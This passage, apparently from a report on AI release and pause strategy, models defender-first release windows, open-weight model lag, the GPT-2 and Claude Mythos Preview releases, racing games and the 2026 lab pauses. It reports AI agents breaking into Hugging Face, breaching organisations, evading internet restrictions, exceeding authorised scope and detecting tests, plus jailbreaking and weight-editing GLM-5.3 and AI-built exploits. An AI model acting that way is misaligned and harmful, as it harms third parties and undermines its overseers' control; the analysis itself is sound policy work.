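| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the better model to both sides speeds up both, but increases the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. In the full game, attacks became more frequent as both sides moved from GPT-4o, an older model, to Mythos Preview, and defenders ended up hardly better off. The best release policy for Mythos Preview was a 24-week window before public release, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than immediate public release.

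The 168-day window depends on assumed inputs, so it should not be read as a recommendation. Landolt and colleagues asked an AI model, GPT-5.1, to play five security experts and estimate the success rates from benchmark results, rather than measuring them. They had no data on what delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of costs and picked one for which a limited window was best. With one flaw instead of two, the best window shrank from 24 weeks to 12. The advantage of having some window was much more stable. When they varied the estimated rates at random, a window beat both immediate release and complete withholding in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model.

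The game also assumes that the attacker cannot get an equally good model elsewhere before the window closes. Commey's model includes that possibility but reduces all the defender's work to a single random delay. Together, the game and Commey's model suggest that a head start is valuable as long as attackers lack a substitute, and that defenders may need several months to use it.

### How far open models lag behind

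The time that open-weight models take to match closed ones roughly indicates how long the effect of withholding a model can last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had lagged frontier closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months.

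The lag on cyberattacks seems to be longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, and on some much longer ones. The best-known long task is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that on the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

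*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) gives a newer estimate. It found that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, performed as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
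| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber tasks (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap on cyber tasks has started to widen. The lag can also change abruptly. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest advances it had seen. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 when the British and American governments tested it. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

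Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so most amateurs would have to rent computing power or pay someone else to host the model. Other models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

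The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models is also a weakest-link outcome, since any one frontier developer could end it by publishing the weights of its best model. Even acting together, the closed developers cannot decide how long the lag lasts, because that depends on how fast companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot catch up.

### GPT-2 and its replicas

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. The company described the design in a paper but released only a small version of the model, because it feared people would use the full version to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Commey counts 264 days between the announcement and the full release.

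OpenAI called this a staged release. It hoped that researchers would use the time to study the smaller versions and that other developers would adopt the same practice. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, was one of the people who tried. In June 2019 he announced that he had trained a model the same size as GPT-2 and planned to publish it. After discussing it with OpenAI and others, he decided not to. He explained in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that he did not think GPT-2 itself was very dangerous. But he thought a later model might be, and he did not want to help set a precedent that whenever a developer withheld a model, someone else would immediately publish a copy. His model also turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's.

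In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld. They said anyone could have trained the replica for about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that keeping it private would achieve little because other people could make their own, and that publishing it would help researchers learn to detect machine-written text.

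The public therefore had a full-size model about six months after OpenAI's announcement and two and a half months before OpenAI released its own. Leahy's decision delayed this by a few weeks at most, and his model would have been a poor substitute. He intended his decision to set a precedent, which might have mattered more, but it did not persuade Gokaslan and Cohen to withhold theirs.

It is hard to find any harm that the staged release prevented. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The replica had been public for more than two months by then, so OpenAI's decision to withhold its own version is unlikely to explain the lack of evidence. GPT-2 was probably not very useful to criminals. OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February, and the smaller versions gave it some evidence before it released the full model, which it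 could not undo.

The case is weak evidence about the effects of withholding more capable models. Two graduates could reproduce GPT-2 because it was cheap to train and OpenAI had explained how it worked. Few people can afford to train a frontier model today, and developers usually publish much less about their methods.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. An Anthropic article, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. AISI found that it was also the first to complete a simulated intrusion into a computer network.

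Anthropic gave selected organisations that defend important software access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of offering it to the public. One of these organisations was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser.

#### What defenders found and fixed

According to Fasano and colleagues, participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This figure comes from Anthropic and counts flaws whether or not anyone had fixed them. Landolt and colleagues give a more useful figure for Firefox. Mozilla reportedly used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

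Measuring a model's marginal benefit, like its marginal risk, requires a baseline, which here is Opus 4.6. If Mozilla could have found about 27 flaws with that older model, access to Mythos Preview accounts for roughly 244 of the 271. The number attributable to access may be lower, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

A fix protects people only once they have installed it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3. They gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox's 200 million users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and build working exploits for six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker could have used the exploits to read the files of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

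An attacker can study a published fix instead of looking for the flaw, a route that Landolt and colleagues included in their game. A defender-first programme can therefore create new dangers if it produces fixes faster than companies can ship them. Mozilla could reduce this risk by shipping fixes sooner after it publishes them.

#### How soon other models matched it

AISI attributed the sudden advance in cyber capabilities to two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month. It did not say the two were equally capable, but Anthropic was evidently not years ahead of its closest competitor. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to paying customers but kept the weights private, so it could still refuse requests and close accounts.

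Zhipu removed that protection when it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test that uses real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

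GLM-5.3 may still be weaker overall. Barry estimates that it is six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a wider range of cyber tasks. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that would put it level with the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. One plausible explanation is that open models catch up on some skills sooner than on others. An attacker who only needs a browser exploit can use GLM-5.3 even if it would fail at a long intrusion.

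Anthropic has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells access to closed models and competes with companies that give theirs away. However, Fasano and colleagues quote a similar assessment from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which less than two weeks earlier had judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but Anthropic got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models when their safeguards were on. Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights so that it refused less often but could still perform most ordinary tasks.

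### What the restriction delayed and what it prevented

A restriction can delay a capability without preventing any harm. Suppose that publishing a model would lead to 100 successful attacks a month, that a rival will publish an equivalent model four months later, and that better software will end the attacks two years from now.

| What the developer does | Attacks over two years |
|---|---|
| Publishes the model immediately | 2,400 |
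| Withholds it from everyone | 2,000 |
| Gives it only to defenders, who fix enough flaws to stop 30% of later attacks | 1,400 |

The last policy prevents 1,000 attacks. The four-month delay accounts for 400 of them and the fixes for the other 600.

As with the engineer who refuses to work on a harmful technology, the delay prevents harm only if the defence arrives on a fixed date. If better software also came four months later, the delay would prevent no attacks, though the fixes would still prevent 720. But attackers who find one flaw fixed may look for another, so fixing 30% of the flaws could prevent far fewer than 30% of the attacks.

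There is reasonable evidence that restricting Mythos Preview caused a delay. People who would not or could not steal a model, or get past the safeguards on a hosted one, had to wait about four months for an open-weight model that matched it on at least one important test. Nobody knows how long sophisticated attackers had to wait. A state agency may already have had equivalent tools, in which case the restriction did not delay it.

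The delay was probably shorter than the 24 weeks in Landolt and colleagues' game. A window that long, opening in April, would have closed in September or October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August. Their figure for the benefit assumes that attackers can use only the older generation of models for the whole window.

The evidence that harm was prevented comes mostly from the fixes. Once users install a fix, that flaw stays closed even after attackers get a better model, so Mozilla's fixes kept protecting those users after GLM-5.3 appeared. Nobody knows how many of the fixed flaws attackers would have found and used, so the amount of harm prevented is unknown. Attackers can still use flaws that participants found but nobody fixed. They can also use flaws in software whose maintainers had no access to Mythos Preview, although those maintainers can now look for them with GLM-5.3.

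The size of the effect also depends on what Anthropic would have done instead. The company does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so the realistic alternative was to offer Mythos Preview to ordinary customers with safeguards. Attackers would have had to get past the safeguards without losing their accounts, and many more defenders could have used the model from the start. Measured against that alternative, the restriction delayed attackers less and hindered defenders more than a comparison with open weights suggests.

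Anthropic also gained from the restriction. Commey points out that a developer earns money and influence from controlling access, whether or not the control makes anyone safer, and may therefore restrict a model for longer than is best for society. A developer that publishes weights may do so too soon, because it gains users and prestige while other people suffer the harm from misuse. A restriction is better judged by what defenders accomplish during it than by the developer's motives. Commey recommends tying the length of a defender-first window to specific achievements, such as tested fixes and protected systems, so that outsiders can check whether defenders are using the time.

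Restricting access to Mythos Preview may have made it harder for rivals to train their models on its outputs, but it did not stop any of them from continuing to develop models. A developer that wanted to slow that development would have to consider whether to pause its own training and whether others would follow.

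## Whether one company can slow a race by stopping

If one developer pauses its training while its rivals continue, it falls behind and the technology arrives at about the same time as it would have anyway. If the rivals also pause, everyone has more time to make the technology safer.

### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or race. Each values the outcome at 4 if both pause, 2 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. Their choices then depend on how much each values racing while the other pauses.

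| What a developer does | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both paused. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause still gains by racing.

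If racing alone is worth only 3, each developer does best by doing the same as the other. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a deer together but only a hare alone. Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is more than two-thirds. Two developers that both want to pause may still race because neither is confident enough that the other will pause.

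Anything that makes racing alone worth less than 4, the payoff when both developers pause, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A fine of 1.5 would do this, and so would enough fear of the technology. If a developer thinks racing has a 25% chance of ending in a disaster that reduces its payoff to 0, the expected payoff falls from 5 to 3.75 for racing alone and from 2 to 1.5 for racing together. But the developer would still need to be 86% sure that its rival would pause before pausing became the better choice.

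Competition discourages companies from holding back. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that whenever a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. The larger these rewards are, the more the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

### Racing to the Precipice

A developer can also stay in the race and take fewer precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

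Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe success at 1, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners.

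Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore chooses the lower safety level whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping *s* at or below *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

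If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, *s*. Lowering safety by a small amount *δ* raises a team's chance of winning by *δ*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it also makes the team's AI less safe in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), again up to a maximum of 1.

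If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to the same maximum. The table below gives the chance of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader's closest rival is likely to be closer behind. Less enmity between teams reduces the danger. With five teams that know nothing about their capabilities, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

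Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know they are close together drop most of their precautions, and the extra caution of a team that knows it is far ahead does not make up for this. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' as well can raise or lower the risk. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows its rival's.

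Coordinating a slowdown is difficult partly because developers can't check that others have paused without learning something about how far they have got. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published a measure of how well its basic models had predicted text over time, and suggested that the measure could help the industry pace itself. Rivals would also learn from the same figures whether they were close behind.

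The model can also be used to estimate roughly how the risk changes when one team stops alone. With five teams that know everything, the risk is 67%. If the leader drops out, the average risk doesn't change, because the runner-up's lead over the third team is, on average, as large as the leader's lead was. If the runner-up drops out instead, the risk falls to 37.5%, because the leader no longer has a close rival. If any of the last three drops out, the risk stays the same.

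These results assume that all the teams fear a disaster equally. The leader's departure makes matters worse if it is much more careful than the others, but helps if it is more reckless. The dispute over whether a company should stop is largely about which is true.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if, or for as long as, named others do too. It can solve even the prisoner's dilemma. If one developer will certainly match whatever its rival does, the rival can no longer race alone and must choose between pausing together, for a payoff of 4, and racing together, for a payoff of 2.

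The developer has to be able to see what its rival is doing. Suppose the rival only pretends to pause, and the developer finds out with probability *d* and starts racing too. The rival can expect 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which is less than the 4 it would get if both paused, provided *d* is above one-third. Mistaken accusations raise this threshold. If there is a 10% chance that the developer wrongly accuses an honest rival and resumes racing while the rival is still paused, an honest rival can expect only 3.6, and the chance of catching a cheat has to be above 47%.

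Some company leaders have said they would join a general pause. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate one if he knew that every other company and country would pause. "I think so," he replied, according to a transcript Shapira quotes in *Special Report*. He added that coordination would be hard.

Two months later, protesters went to the offices of other leading AI companies to ask each one to promise to stop AI research if every other company agreed to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reported that the protesters skipped Google DeepMind because Hassabis had informally agreed, and that Anthropic was interested but had made no explicit commitment. Hassabis's statement may not bind his company. Shapira later pointed to a mocking picture that Sébastien Krier, one of Google DeepMind's policy leads, had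 posted in reply to support for a coordinated slowdown, and said it left people unsure whether Hassabis spoke for the company.

A promise to stop only if every developer joins is also easy to make, because it may never take effect. If each of ten developers had an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all ten would join is only 35%. A promise that depended on just three specific developers would have a 73% chance of taking effect, but it would leave the other seven free to continue.

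OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the unusual promise that the company will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met these conditions.

Other clauses allow a company to take fewer precautions when its rivals do. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind also says in its safety framework that its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

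Such a clause may discourage corner-cutting, since a rival gains less from going first if it expects others to match it. But the threat won't stop a rival that is more optimistic about the danger, and one careless developer could lower standards at all the others.

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a lead loses less by pausing, but an American frontier developer seldom has a large lead over the others, so the condition may rarely be met. If every company adopted the same rule, only the leader would ever pause, and only until the others caught up.

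In June Anthropic called for developers to have the option of slowing down together. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company wanted people to discuss an option it was unlikely ever to take, while citing less cautious rivals as its reason to continue. Companies can express support for a pause without giving anything up, so their statements are weak evidence that the race is a stag hunt. Their actions when a pause would require some sacrifice are better evidence.

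### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work between July and September 2026. Most of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Rodriguez links that delay to the discovery that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking.

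At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. It covered all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents during the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

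| Company | What it paused | What came before | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for deployment | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Concern about Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Breaches of three organisations | Several weeks |
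| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent evading internet restrictions | Probably under two months |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | No particular incident | At least six weeks, from November to January |

The length of OpenAI's September pause is uncertain. The company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in tests, but by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. It had probably resumed training by then, although some of the work on those models may predate the pause.

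There is no sign that any of these pauses persuaded a rival to stop. Anthropic paused in August, soon after OpenAI, but Anthropic had its own security failures to fix. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and sold shares to the public for the first time.

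On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a further delay. Freedom Bunker reported that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want, and to protect the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it might last longer. Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it was better at detecting misuse.

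Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. He wanted Congress to set limits for everyone, rather than asking rivals to match the delay, and wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

These cases show that a frontier developer can stop work for weeks and remain among the leaders. They are weaker evidence about whether one company can slow the others, because the pauses were short, most followed a company's own accidents, and no company had promised to keep pausing if its rivals paused too.

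The benefits for safety are also uncertain. Rodriguez reports that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that outside testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether Astra was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, a few days after lifting the hold on its largest training run.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, published *Against SURA*. He used SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to mean the view that companies and countries that take the danger seriously must stop building more powerful AI, whether or not others follow, and that employees should quit.

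Alexander wants a pause that everyone joins. In March he published an imaginary debate on Astral Codex Ten, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter keeps proposing a verified agreement with China while an opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone. The supporter says he doesn't think a unilateral pause would work either.

Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Alexander, sets out his argument roughly as follows:

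1. An agreement to pause would be the best outcome, but it probably won't happen.
2. Without one, survival depends largely on the companies that take alignment seriously.
3. A careful company that stops gives up its chance to influence the result.
4. People should therefore work for an agreement while preparing for its failure.

Alexander uses "Plan A" for the attempt to reach an agreement and "Plan C" for everything else. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes how Plan C is meant to work. Careful companies first build the largest lead they can. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

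Plan C therefore includes a pause, and how long it can last depends on the size of the lead. Similarly, in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. A company that pauses now uses up some of its lead while AI is less dangerous, and has less time for a later pause, which might be more valuable.

A reader commenting on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that a company or country announcing a halt alone would not be credible without assurances, and would give an advantage to the least responsible developers.

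Plan C's weak point is the size of the lead. Amodei estimates that American developers are at most a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single careful company would therefore have only a few months for its final safety work. It could have up to a year if all its American rivals joined the pause, but that would require much of the coordination that Plan C is meant to work without.

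### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier developer stops training more capable models and announces the pause. During the pause, its researchers work on alignment and its existing products, so it doesn't have to lay them off. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the developer resumes training.

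This reduces how much a company loses by pausing alone. In the stag hunt, suppose a short pause alone is worth 1 instead of 0. Pausing is then the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to follow, down from 67%. If a short pause alone were worth 1.5, the threshold would fall to 33%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a shorter pause doesn't remove the rival's temptation to race, because racing while the other company pauses is still worth 5. But if the rival knows that the pause will soon end unless it joins, it can't enjoy that advantage for long, so it might prefer to join and keep the pause going.

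A company that goes first can also define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which Irving thinks is much easier than agreeing on a definition across an industry. Other companies could help strengthen the definition later.

Alexander prefers to ask companies for conditional commitments, which he thinks they would accept more easily than a pause. Irving denies that this is always easier. A company told to stop training at least knows what to do, but one that makes a conditional commitment has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals and on reasoning about how they will respond, and companies seldom act on evidence like that.

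Irving's plan avoids only part of the difficulty. Before deciding whether to resume training, the company must judge whether its rivals have done enough to count as following. A rival might have paused its largest training run but continued many smaller ones. It would help if the company set a date in advance and resumed training unless certain named rivals had announced a pause by then, but someone would still have to check the rivals' claims.

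Another post, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, argues that a brief pause by Anthropic would carry little risk, because other companies could not catch up much in that time. It suggests that a pause might open serious talks with China about regulation. It adds that a pause might not scare off investors, since earlier decisions that seemed likely to cost Anthropic money appeared to help it.

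Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Mowshowitz takes a position between Irving's and Alexander's. He agrees that stopping completely, with no plan for what follows, could harm a careful company's chances. He also thinks it is right to prepare in case an agreement fails, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects more moderate forms of SURA to help on balance, even if no agreement follows. He says the practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

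A pause also helps only if the extra time is useful. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists three things that safe development requires: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risks, and the ability to restrain development when necessary. Moving researchers from capabilities to alignment, as Irving suggests, would use restraint to make progress on safety. A company that only postponed its next training run would gain much less.

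### What they disagree about in fact

Much of the dispute is about probabilities. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander put the overall chance of catastrophe from AI at 25% and gave a really good version of Plan C at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it was wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz was unsure, but thought the companies might fail to carry out a workable plan, and that even an AI with the right goals might lead to disaster if people had no good plan for what to do with it.

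These estimates affect how much a lone pause has to achieve. Suppose a general pause is 10% likely and would give the world a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Without one, the world's chance is lower, and it falls further if a careful company has given up its lead. The table shows how likely a general pause would have to become for a company that stops alone to do more good than harm.

| Chance of avoiding catastrophe without a general pause | If stopping alone lowers that chance by 5 points | If stopping alone lowers it by 1 point |
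|---|---|---|
| 75% | 28% | 14% |
| 30% | 16% | 11% |

An optimist with Alexander's estimate would want strong evidence that stopping for good could nearly triple the odds of an agreement, while a pessimist would need a much smaller increase. Even the optimist might find a short pause of the kind Irving proposes justified, because less would be lost if it failed.

No one has good evidence about the size of the increase. The pauses of 2026 didn't lead rivals to pause, but no company had designed them to. They did get attention, as do public resignations, which Mowshowitz thinks obviously help to raise the alarm. Attention may not lead to an agreement, though.

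How much of its lead a company or country would lose by slowing down is also an empirical question. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common assumption that if America slowed down, China would continue at the same speed and overtake it. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely.

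ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American developers have already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if those developers slowed down. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

Its argument about computing power relies on the fact that each further step in capability takes many times more computing power than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its computing power falls behind by less than a third of a step. This is encouraging for a country that slows down alone, but less so for a single company, whose closest rivals probably depend much less on copying it than a country's rivals do.

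Lifland accepts that a slowdown is desirable but doubts that America could slow down enough alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. ChinaTalk's estimate, even if correct, would therefore support a pause of months but not the years Lifland wants.

People also disagree about whether a company can influence the others without leading the race. Amodei believes Anthropic can raise standards by showing that responsible practices are possible. In his second essay on pacing AI, he described asking new hires to tell the companies they had turned down that a particular Anthropic practice had attracted them. Those companies then usually became more interested in the practice.

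In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds it believable that a leading company can influence rivals to adopt its standards, but says a company in second place could do the same. If he is right, a careful company could give up some of its lead without losing this influence. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, so he expects little benefit from rivals adopting them.

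### What they disagree about in ethics

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Suppose a careful company's AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a careless rival's has a 15% chance. If the rival were certain to build first once the careful company stopped, a consequentialist would probably tell the careful company to continue. Someone else may think no company has the right to impose a 10% chance of death on people who have not agreed to it.

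Mowshowitz says he doesn't generally judge acts by fixed moral rules, but building something that might kill everyone still seems to him "rather deontologically evil", meaning wrong regardless of its consequences. He rejects the defence that somebody else would do it anyway. He allows that the consequences could sometimes outweigh this objection, but he wants people to admit they are doing something wrong.

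Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, bases his objection on a rule he admired in Alexander's earlier writing, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He thinks Plan C fails this test because it calls for people who believe they are the good ones to build dangerous AI before the bad ones do, and the other side can reason the same way.

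If each developer in the two-developer game follows the rule "race if you are more careful than your rival", and each sincerely believes that it is, both race and each gets 2. A developer needs only a little vanity to believe this, since people at most companies probably think they are more responsible than their competitors.

Buterin's test counts against Plan C, but it does not show that a company should stop regardless of what others do. If everyone follows the rule "always stop", each gets 4, but a developer that follows it alone gets 0. The rule "stop if the others agree to stop" also gives each developer 4 when everyone follows it, and it protects a developer whose rival refuses. However, everyone may wait for someone else to make the first offer. Irving's temporary pause is one way to make that offer.

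*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin, which fits this conditional rule. Alexander's first choice was for everyone, including governments, to pause together, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. If both failed, he saw no reason to press the better side to surrender. He compared doing so to asking Ukraine to stop fighting, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

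Ben Pace thought these comparisons left out the most important feature of the race. In one of his own, a country learns that a hostile neighbour is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction. A third country starts building the same weapons so that it can make the threat first and then disarm the neighbour. Pace asked whether anyone who had stopped the neighbour should reward or punish the third country.

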